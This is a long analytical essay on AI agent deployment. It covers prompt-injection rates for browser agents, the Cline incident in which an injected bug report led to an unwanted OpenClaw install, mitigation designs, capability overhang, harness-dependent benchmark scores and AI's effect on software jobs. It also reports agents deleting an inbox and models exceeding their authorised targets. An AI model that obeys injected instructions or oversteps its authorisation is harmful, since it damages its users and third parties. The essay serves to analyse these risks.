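Anthropic's results for browser agents have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat found in Anthropic's figures from May that the previous model, Opus 4.8, failed 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. These are strong results, but they come from the company that sells the agent and cover only the attacks it tried. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful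 risk".

Even when an attack is unlikely to succeed against any one person, an attacker who targets many people can still expect some successes. If an attacker sent one message to each of 10,000 people whose agents failed 0.2% of the time, about 20 attacks would succeed. Real attacks may succeed less often than those selected for the benchmark, but attackers can also send each person more than one message.

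Agents already in use may be far weaker against prompt injection than the newest models. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 such agents in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. This result comes from one assessor and deserves less weight than the benchmark. But in July, four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, in four ways within ten days (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026).

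### From "unsolved" to "safe for now"

Prompt injection remains unsolved, but it has not stopped the deployment of AI agents. Someone might have found the flaw reassuring, expecting sensible people not to give such easily hijacked agents access to anything important until it was fixed.

An agent vulnerable to prompt injection is still useful. A driverless car that cannot turn left is useless as a taxi, so that flaw prevents its deployment. But an agent that will follow instructions in a stranger's email can still sort the other 500 emails perfectly well, and its owner benefits every day and may never notice the flaw. Prompt injection therefore does not delay t1 (ability), and it can delay t2 (widespread use) only if people decide to wait.

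Users mostly did not wait for a fix to prompt injection before adopting OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. It can manage email and calendars, run programs and browse the web, and it acts without being asked. Krebs on Security (2026) points out that it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, which is also when a hijacked agent can do the most damage. James Wilson, a technology editor, told the site that he would not use such agents without isolating them first, but that many people just install them on their laptops.

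It is hard to say how many people use OpenClaw. One developer had his OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for other agents. More than 1.5 million agents were registered there within a week, but one person can register many. A consumer survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures is more useful, though it covers agents in general. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that 36% had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

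The lower figure for financial accounts suggests that some people hold back when the stakes are obvious. They may be less careful than they think, because anyone who controls an email account can often reset the passwords to other accounts.

### The Cline incident

Cline is a coding assistant that programmers install on their own machines. Its developers had set up an AI agent to sort bug reports, and any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger it by submitting one. On 28 January 2026 an attacker submitted a report containing an instruction for the agent. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of systems received a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for and that had full access to the machine.

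This account comes from the security firm grith.ai, as reported by Krebs on Security, and does not establish what the attacker gained. Prompt injection was not the only cause, since better security around the release process could have stopped the attack. But the injection made the attack possible, and the victims had not chosen to let an agent read strangers' messages.

The known harm from prompt injection so far looks modest relative to the number of agents in use, but that may change. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools for prompt injection.

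SQL injection, an older flaw in websites that use databases, is a discouraging precedent because people built the websites before protecting them, even though the flaw had a proper fix. According to David C, researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few were protected. Habits improved only after a decade of breaches.

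### Confirmation requests and limited access

Developers have taken steps to limit the risk. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and recommends that users stay logged out of websites where possible while using it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence on how much it helps for models to ask users for confirmation. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. In some runs, it also told them when to stop and ask the user. These tests cover unintended actions in general, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. The instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the instructions, 4.5% with them).

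Confirmation also works only if the agent remembers to ask. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox by mistake, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

A firmer approach is to limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads. Willison warns that an attacker can steal private data from any agent that has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send messages out. Removing any one of these three conditions blocks the theft. David C recommends that an agent reading someone's message have no more privileges than the sender. An agent that reads email from strangers could then summarise it but not make payments. Microsoft's FIDES system controls how information flows through an agent, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes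 it as a way to prevent these attacks outright.

These designs would protect some work and data, because a person would still have to approve the payments. Companies may not want them for the same reason. The Record notes that a person who proposed one such design admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Customers who buy an agent to avoid doing the work will probably prefer one that asks for approval less often.

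OpenAI has since moved towards agents that work with less supervision. In September 2026 it described "dots", always-on agents that follow up on work across email and messaging. In automated tests, OpenAI exposed them to 16,600 malicious emails and recorded no successful attack, but human testers found weaknesses. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules in response. It judged the agents fit to launch while it continued to address known vulnerabilities, because exploiting those vulnerabilities typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

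The decision to deploy may well be reasonable. People use email although nobody has solved phishing, and banning email would do far more harm than it prevented. But anyone who accepts this argument is relying on OpenAI's safeguards and judgment for protection, because the unsolved problem of prompt injection no longer prevents deployment.

### Who pays when an agent obeys a stranger

The person who deploys an agent gets the benefit, and other people bear part of the risk. Cline's developers saved time on bug reports, while their users got the unwanted software. Someone who lets an agent read her email also exposes everyone who has written to her in confidence.

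A hypothetical firm could save $50,000 a year by deploying an agent. Each year, there is a 2% chance that an attacker uses the agent to cause a breach costing the firm $1 million and its customers $4 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, twice what the agent saves. But the firm's share is only $20,000, so it would expect to gain $30,000 a year and deploys the agent. If the law made it pay for the whole breach, it would expect to lose $50,000 a year and have good reason to wait.

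This cannot explain everything, because people who run OpenClaw on their own laptops bear much of the risk themselves, and many of them probably do not understand it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, expects the economics to make widespread adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". He has some incentive to say so, since insecure agents are good for his business, but events so far have mostly matched his prediction.

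In radiology, insurers refused to cover unsupervised software and public programmes refused to pay for it. Agents on ordinary computers have few such gatekeepers, and OpenClaw has almost none because its code is public and anyone can run it. Only developers, employers and individual users could still refuse.

Prompt injection restrains use only when someone refuses to release or use the software. None of the developers described here refused. OpenAI released Atlas and approved dots, Anthropic released its browser agent, OpenClaw's creator published his code, and Cline's team connected an agent to the public. All five deployments came at least three years after Willison said he wanted to be able to secure such software before shipping it. Partial refusals were more common. Some agents requested confirmation, and some users kept agents away from their bank accounts.

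Employers' restrictions on agents are harder to count, because a firm that bans agents from its computers or allows them only in isolated systems has little reason to announce it. Many firms may have such restrictions, which would protect their data and perhaps delay some changes to their employees' jobs. But managers can lift these restrictions quickly, and falling failure rates will give them a reason to do so even if nobody ever fixes the flaw.

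## Capability overhang: ability that exists but is not yet used

If a firm bans AI agents and lifts the ban three years later, its staff get access to three years of improvements in the agents in one day. Because of capability overhangs like this, some people think the effects of AI, which have been mild so far, could grow abruptly.

"Overhang" has three meanings. A hardware overhang is computing power that better software could use. An elicitation overhang is ability that an existing model would show with better prompts, tools or harnesses. A deployment overhang is the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

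### Computing power waiting for software

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, imagine that computers keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". By the time somebody finds those algorithms, there is a vast amount of cheap computing power to run them on. Copies of the program soon outnumber people, and each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would remain rare because hardly anyone could afford to run it.

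The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of one chapter, a participant asked why a project would reach human-level intelligence without already using the cheap hardware available to it. Another commenter thought developers had probably used up this overhang, which could happen only once. A third suggested that programs below some level might be unable to use the extra resources, but admitted that the sudden change at that level would also need explaining.

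The sceptics have mostly been right so far. AI companies have used their chips rather than leaving them idle until an insight came, and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on more. But a milder overhang appears whenever a developer finishes training a model, because the developer already has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word), and generating a token takes about two. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The same amount of computation could generate about 30 trillion tokens, although the real figure would be lower because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

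### Drawing more out of an existing model

Davidson and colleagues mostly studied elicitation. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after the expensive initial training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it make 100 attempts and pick the best. Different techniques help on different tests, so the researchers converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique raises a model's score, the gain is the training computation needed to reach the higher score without the technique, divided by the training computation the developer used.

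In one example, a program that checks mathematical solutions learned to judge each step instead of only the final answer, which raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A larger model with about 200 times as much initial training had scored 20 points higher than a smaller one, 72% against 52%. If multiplying computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times the computation (200^(8/20)). The extra training took roughly 0.001% as much computation as the original training, although people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning.

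Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The cost of running the model ranged from unchanged to 100 times as high.

The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that favored their techniques. An enormous gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. The formula gives 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques on mathematics problems, and the researchers consider some of these figures implausible. They also doubt that the gains from several techniques simply multiply. Since 2023, developers have made step-by-step reasoning and tool use part of ordinary training, so today's models might have less unused ability.

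### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the test made of short games without instructions, showed that a good deal was left. In September 2026 ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

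The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores on each harness, achieved at different levels of reasoning effort. The harness mattered more than the effort, since Astra scored far higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely reason in July, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it. Without retraining, Sol's score on the public games rose from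 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of the previous amount.

This also happens with other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

ARC Prize treats only Astra's 62.7% as a like-for-like score because memory features differ between companies. A score that depends on those features measures the model and its maker's software together. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and The Next Web admits it did so too. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

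OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its customers use, since it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning. This is reasonable, because a harness that discards this reasoning may handicap some models more than others, even though it treats them all alike. ARC Prize now reports both the standard score, which is better for ranking models, and the higher score, which is better evidence of what Astra can do.

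### Safety decisions based on one test

Safety decisions should normally use the higher score, because criminals with access to a model will not limit themselves to a minimal harness. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous skill, but tests of dangerous skills also need a harness. If a company had promised to restrict any model that scored 80% on such a test and got results like Astra's, whether it had to restrict the model would depend on which harness its staff happened to use.

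Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound, because somebody may find a better technique after release. They also suggest leaving a safety buffer by taking precautions at a score below the one considered dangerous. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as met once a model passed half the tasks.

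It is hard to say how large the buffer should be. OpenAI's two settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, while the change of harness multiplied Astra's score at low effort by 5.6. If a score of 80% were dangerous, the buffer would have to start at 28% to allow for Sol's improvement and at 14% to allow for Astra's. A buffer that wide would restrict many harmless models, so companies have a commercial reason to choose a narrower one. Davidson and colleagues note that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor customers' use and can cut off risky users. Developers cannot do that once they have published a model's parameters.

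Reassuring results have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI gives this result as one reason to delegate tasks to Astra with more confidence. The improvement is surely real, but a test can miss rare failures, and a harness with more tools or a longer memory could give the model opportunities that the test did not.

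### How much of the ability people use

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. OpenAI counted the tokens its models used for reasoning for each ChatGPT Plus subscriber, assuming that harder requests need more reasoning. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many. Even among regular users of ChatGPT's paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

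OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, since comparing users with each other does not show the most the tools can do. Its experiment with Sol suggests that higher token use can also reflect a badly arranged task rather than harder work, because the better set-up scored three times as high with a sixth of the output.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the paper is also advertising, and that the 19% may include people who have no data to analyse. Nor do the figures show that heavy users are more productive because of AI.

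OpenAI has also changed what it means by the term. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. A firm could close the gap described in the January paper by having all its staff use every feature constantly, and still get no value from AI.

Surveys of firms come closer to measuring effects on work. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. According to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap*, 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on earnings, the same as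 the year before.

Large organisations supplied 36% of the responses, which implies that about 28% of all respondents were scaling agents somewhere. But IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the share at only 12% for IT departments, the highest of any function, and 3% for manufacturing. Most organisations that are scaling agents are evidently doing so in at most a few departments. The true shares may be lower, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling and the survey probably attracted people interested in AI.

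### Falling prices

The cost of running AI does not seem to be the main thing keeping firms from using it more. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly 40-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and 63 cents in two. OpenAI sells AI and cites no independent price data, but the 400-fold fall on ARC-AGI-1 was even steeper.

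Firms' bills can still rise, because many buy the newest model instead of paying less for last year's ability. The Next Web cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort.

The share of organisations that report an effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37%. If price had been the main obstacle to profiting from AI, a price fall anywhere near 40-fold should have raised that share. This is only weak evidence, because an organisation counts the same whether AI adds a little to its profits or doubles them.

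### Sudden effects or slow reorganisation

Some people infer from the overhang that large effects could arrive almost at once. Solis's *Something big is happening with AI* describes a widely shared essay in which Matt Shumer compares the present to the time just before the COVID closures, when the worry still seemed overblown. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the closures came suddenly on government orders, and no such order will make every firm adopt AI at the same time.

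A better argument for sudden effects is that gradual improvement in AI could abruptly change what employers want to do. An insurer whose claims clerk costs $60,000 a year has no reason to replace her with an AI agent that costs $80,000, including the cost of checking its work. If better reliability lowers that to $40,000, the insurer has a strong reason to switch, and so does every other insurer with similar clerks.

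Narayanan answers that wanting to use a new technology is not enough. *What will be left for us to work on?* describes factories where one big steam engine drove all the machinery through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, the owners replaced the boiler with an electric generator, expecting a large saving, and were disappointed. Electricity let them take power wherever they needed it, but to benefit from this they had to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and countries needed new labour laws. These changes took about 40 years. On this account, the factories had a large deployment overhang for decades, and removing any single obstacle would not have ended it.

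The economist Luis Garicano expects AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution, but he told Mounk that weak links will limit growth. If a company needs three years to find a drug and seven to test it and get it approved, an AI that finds drugs instantly only cuts the total from ten years to seven. In Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, chief technology officer Kevin Scott agrees that there is an overhang but similarly warns against expecting "crazy fast deployment everywhere", because firms that produce code faster still have to wait for integration, governance and organisational change.

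But Scott also says that nothing slows him down when he builds a prototype from scratch. This is a problem for the factory analogy, because a new firm has no old layout to rearrange, and renting AI models takes much less capital than building a factory. If new insurers with a tenth of the staff can take customers from old ones, clerks could lose their jobs quickly even if their employers never reorganise. The need to get licences and win customers' trust would slow this down in insurance, but probably much less in software.

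Yes-or-no questions about adoption, like the one the US Census Bureau regularly puts to firms, can't settle the disagreement, because a firm with one chatbot subscription can give the same answer as a firm run mostly by agents. More useful data would include:

- how soon employment and output change after a specific obstacle falls, such as a signature rule or an insurer's exclusion
- whether firms founded since 2023 take market share with far fewer workers than older competitors
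- whether firms keep getting more value from the *same* model for years after its release, as Narayanan's view predicts

McKinsey's results so far fit Narayanan's view better than the expectation of sudden change, since more large organisations are scaling agents but the share reporting an effect on earnings has not changed. However, people who expect sudden change also expect little to happen before it, so calm years cannot refute them. To make their view testable, they would need to name the obstacle and say roughly when it will be overcome. Narayanan's claim that adaptation takes decades is easier to refute, because it would be wrong if a few large industries reorganised around agents by 2031.

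Narayanan's answer is less reassuring about human control than about jobs, because a better harness takes weeks to build rather than decades, and he and Kapoor accept that attackers can avoid the delays that slow adoption elsewhere.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

The hardware overhang comes up again in arguments about whether governments or companies should pause training more powerful models. Opponents of a pause argue that chips would pile up while it lasted and developers would train a far larger model as soon as it ended. Supporters think the extra time would reduce the risk.

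The effect of a pause depends on what else stops with it. The table shows the size of the largest training run so far in four hypothetical cases, with the run in year 0 set to 1. Computing power normally quadruples each year, and the pause ends at the start of year 2.

| Invented case | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Pause, but companies keep buying chips | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
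| The same, with growth afterwards limited to fourfold a year | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Pause, and companies stop buying chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If companies keep buying chips during a pause and nobody limits them afterwards, run size would jump from 1 to 16, as the opponents say. However, no run would be larger than it would have been at the same date without a pause. People would lose the intermediate model, which might have revealed a fault while it was still fairly harmless. They would gain two years to prepare, but that isn't worth the loss if they waste the time. Limiting growth afterwards or halting chip purchases would avoid the jump, but either would be harder to agree on and enforce than a simple pause.

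Software complicates this because existing models would keep improving during a pause on large training runs, through cheap techniques applied after training, which the pause would not cover. Davidson and colleagues conclude that rules on training need to extend to these techniques and to deployment. The improvements would give people some of the intermediate steps that opponents of a pause fear losing. But larger models often benefit more from such techniques, so developers who had spent two years refining them could get an even bigger jump from the first large model after the pause.

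A pause in training also would not stop firms from adopting existing models. They could spend the two years reorganising around them, which would shrink the deployment overhang. Like the insurers in the invented example who used a technical delay to replace their software, they would then adopt the next model much faster, and their employees would have less warning.

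## Software development and entry-level hiring

Technical barriers fell earlier in software development than in most occupations, partly because programs can check much of the code automatically. Few legal limits apply to using AI in this work, and developers have nothing like the licences and payment rules that protect radiologists. If technical problems and laws were the only things protecting jobs, many software engineers should have lost theirs by now.

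AI companies say their models already write most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Snap's chief executive said that AI generated 65% of the company's new code. Both figures are the companies' own counts, and Anthropic sells a coding agent.

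These shares are a poor measure of how much labour AI saves. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper that summarised earlier studies, in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, a developer who had spent 9% of their time coding could do 10% more work, and one who had spent 61% could do 156% more.

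### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for as much AI use as its developers wanted, so the results are probably closer to a best case than an average one.

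The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give increases of about 14% and 18%, both statistically uncertain. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

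The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Banks and insurers with decades-old systems can probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the researchers could not measure the value of the extra code.

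The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by letting AI review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

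The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. But that measure would not capture undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company is not unusual in reviewing less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

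### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and records of their AI use. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. However, the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. In four app stores, developers published moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

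The 30% figure may leave out part of the newest tools' effect. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the human steps that follow coding, such as reviewing, testing and releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. A simplified model shows how much this matters. Let *C* be the amount of coding that gets done and *H* the amount of everything else, both set to 1 before AI. Releases are then:

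(*a* × *C*^−3 + (1 − *a*) × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With *a* set to 0.57, a 180% increase in coding produces the 30% increase in releases.

| Coding | Everything else | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as much | Unchanged | 30% |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 33% |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 87% |

In this model, even infinitely fast coding would add almost nothing to what AI has already achieved. But if AI also let teams do 50% more of the other work, the increase in releases would nearly triple. Engineers' jobs therefore depend much more on whether AI can do that other work than on whether it gets better at coding.

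### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a three-layer sandwich in which a team decides what to build, executes the plan and delivers the result. AI has compressed the middle layer, but they argue that humans will keep doing the other two, which resist automation for reasons that better models won't remove.

Deciding requires understanding users, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make more of these decisions over time. But once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it for that too, so a company can gain an advantage only from the harder decisions that AI can't yet make. Delivering includes testing the software and being accountable if it fails. Both layers require people who understand the system well, and gaining that understanding takes time even when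 AI writes the code quickly.

Some evidence also suggests that supervising agents is hard work. The programmer Simon Willison reports that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. Open-source developers who volunteered records of their sessions kept only 44% of the code their agents produced. Code that agents wrote without supervision introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human-written code.

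Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to stay steady, and perhaps grow, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Farm mechanisation destroyed jobs partly because people can eat only so much, but demand for software doesn't seem close to a limit. Demirer and colleagues found that app use stayed flat, which is a problem for this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have many processes to automate.

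Programmers who only turn specifications into code are already doing worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tracked them separately from software engineers for over two decades, and their numbers have been shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) finds this distinction useful for understanding what AI can and cannot do. Willison (2026) thinks the evidence still does not support the idea of mass unemployment.

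Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Demirer and colleagues for evidence of human bottlenecks, but Eastwood reports that those researchers expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves. Demirer thinks AI can already help with any process that does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. His first advice to managers is to make teams smaller, although he also suggests that companies could keep all their developers and run more teams.

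Accountability is another difficulty. One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for people to keep checking code is that today's AI is too unreliable, which is a technical barrier. If AI becomes reliable enough, they would rely on norms, law and policy to keep people accountable. They think badly supervised agents are rare enough that cases make the news, but admit that nobody has good data on this. Within a year of the new target, about a third of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied had no human review. No law prevented this, although the managers may have judged the risk correctly, since reversals did not rise.

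Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. One crane operator can move loads that once took many labourers, so engineers could remain important even if fewer are needed. The number needed depends on how much more software people build.

So far, demand has kept employment growing, though more slowly. A study by Federal Reserve economists estimates that employment of American coders has grown about 3 percentage points a year less since ChatGPT than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the study, find this mostly reassuring, partly because the study can't count people who became self-employed. But over three and a half years, a difference of that size leaves about 10% fewer jobs than there would have been.

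### Layoffs that cite AI

If companies' announcements are accurate, AI has already replaced many workers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) reports that employers cited AI more than any other reason in the first half of 2026, for 101,743 cuts, or 23% of the total. Total cuts were nearly 40% lower than a year earlier, largely because the government had cut so many jobs in 2025.

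IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) gives a nine-month figure of 120,136. Subtracting the first half leaves 18,393 for July to September, or about 6,100 a month, down from about 17,000 a month in the first half. These figures are weak evidence of a trend in either direction, because a few large companies can move the count and AI-linked cuts rose again in November.

Companies also have reasons to blame layoffs on AI when it is not the cause, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI washing". In CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026), the economist Greg Daco explains that investors usually dislike layoffs but respond well to a company that says it is adopting AI. Block, a payments company, cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap's cuts followed an investor's campaign to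 reduce costs. The press linked Intuit's 3,000 cuts to AI, but its chief executive denied any connection.

New York asks employers to say in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said it was, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices, or 0.2%. Employers may underreport AI on a government form, just as they may exaggerate it to investors. The true share of layoffs caused by AI probably lies between 0.2% and 23%, which is too wide a range to be very informative.

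Some companies cut jobs because of AI even though AI hasn't taken over the work. A psychologist at the hiring platform HiBob told CBS that companies are moving money from staff to technology, and Meta began laying off 8,000 people as it shifted its investment towards AI. Other companies cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. In a survey of executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had introduced. Employers who overestimate AI can therefore cut jobs while technical shortcomings still prevent it from doing the work.

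### What the employment studies compare

Layoffs are also a poor guide because a firm that needs fewer staff can more easily stop replacing people who leave than dismiss employees, which costs money and loses their knowledge of the business. Researchers have therefore focused on employment and hiring, especially among young people.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow full-time employees of the same firms, with occupations sorted into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed groups had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. This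 19% shortfall is often mistaken for a 19% fall in employment. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses. The decline among young workers comes from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Where they mostly use it to help with their work, employment is flat or rising. The researchers suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than practical experience, which new graduates mostly lack.

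Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

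The Budget Lab at Yale University examined whether the mix of occupations was changing as it would if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the Lab's researchers describe a mostly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in its newer analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

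The Burning Glass Institute published a more worrying report with RAISE US, which former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers projected white-collar employment from its growth between 2005 and 2019, and found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer such jobs than projected.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Finding |
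|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees | Ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap |
| Fairlie and Wu, September 2026 | National household survey | Recent graduates with earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Yale Budget Lab, 2025 | Mix of occupations since November 2022 | The shift that large-scale automation would cause | Mostly stable |
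| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November 2026 | White-collar employment | Extended trend from 2005–19 | 1.5 million fewer jobs |

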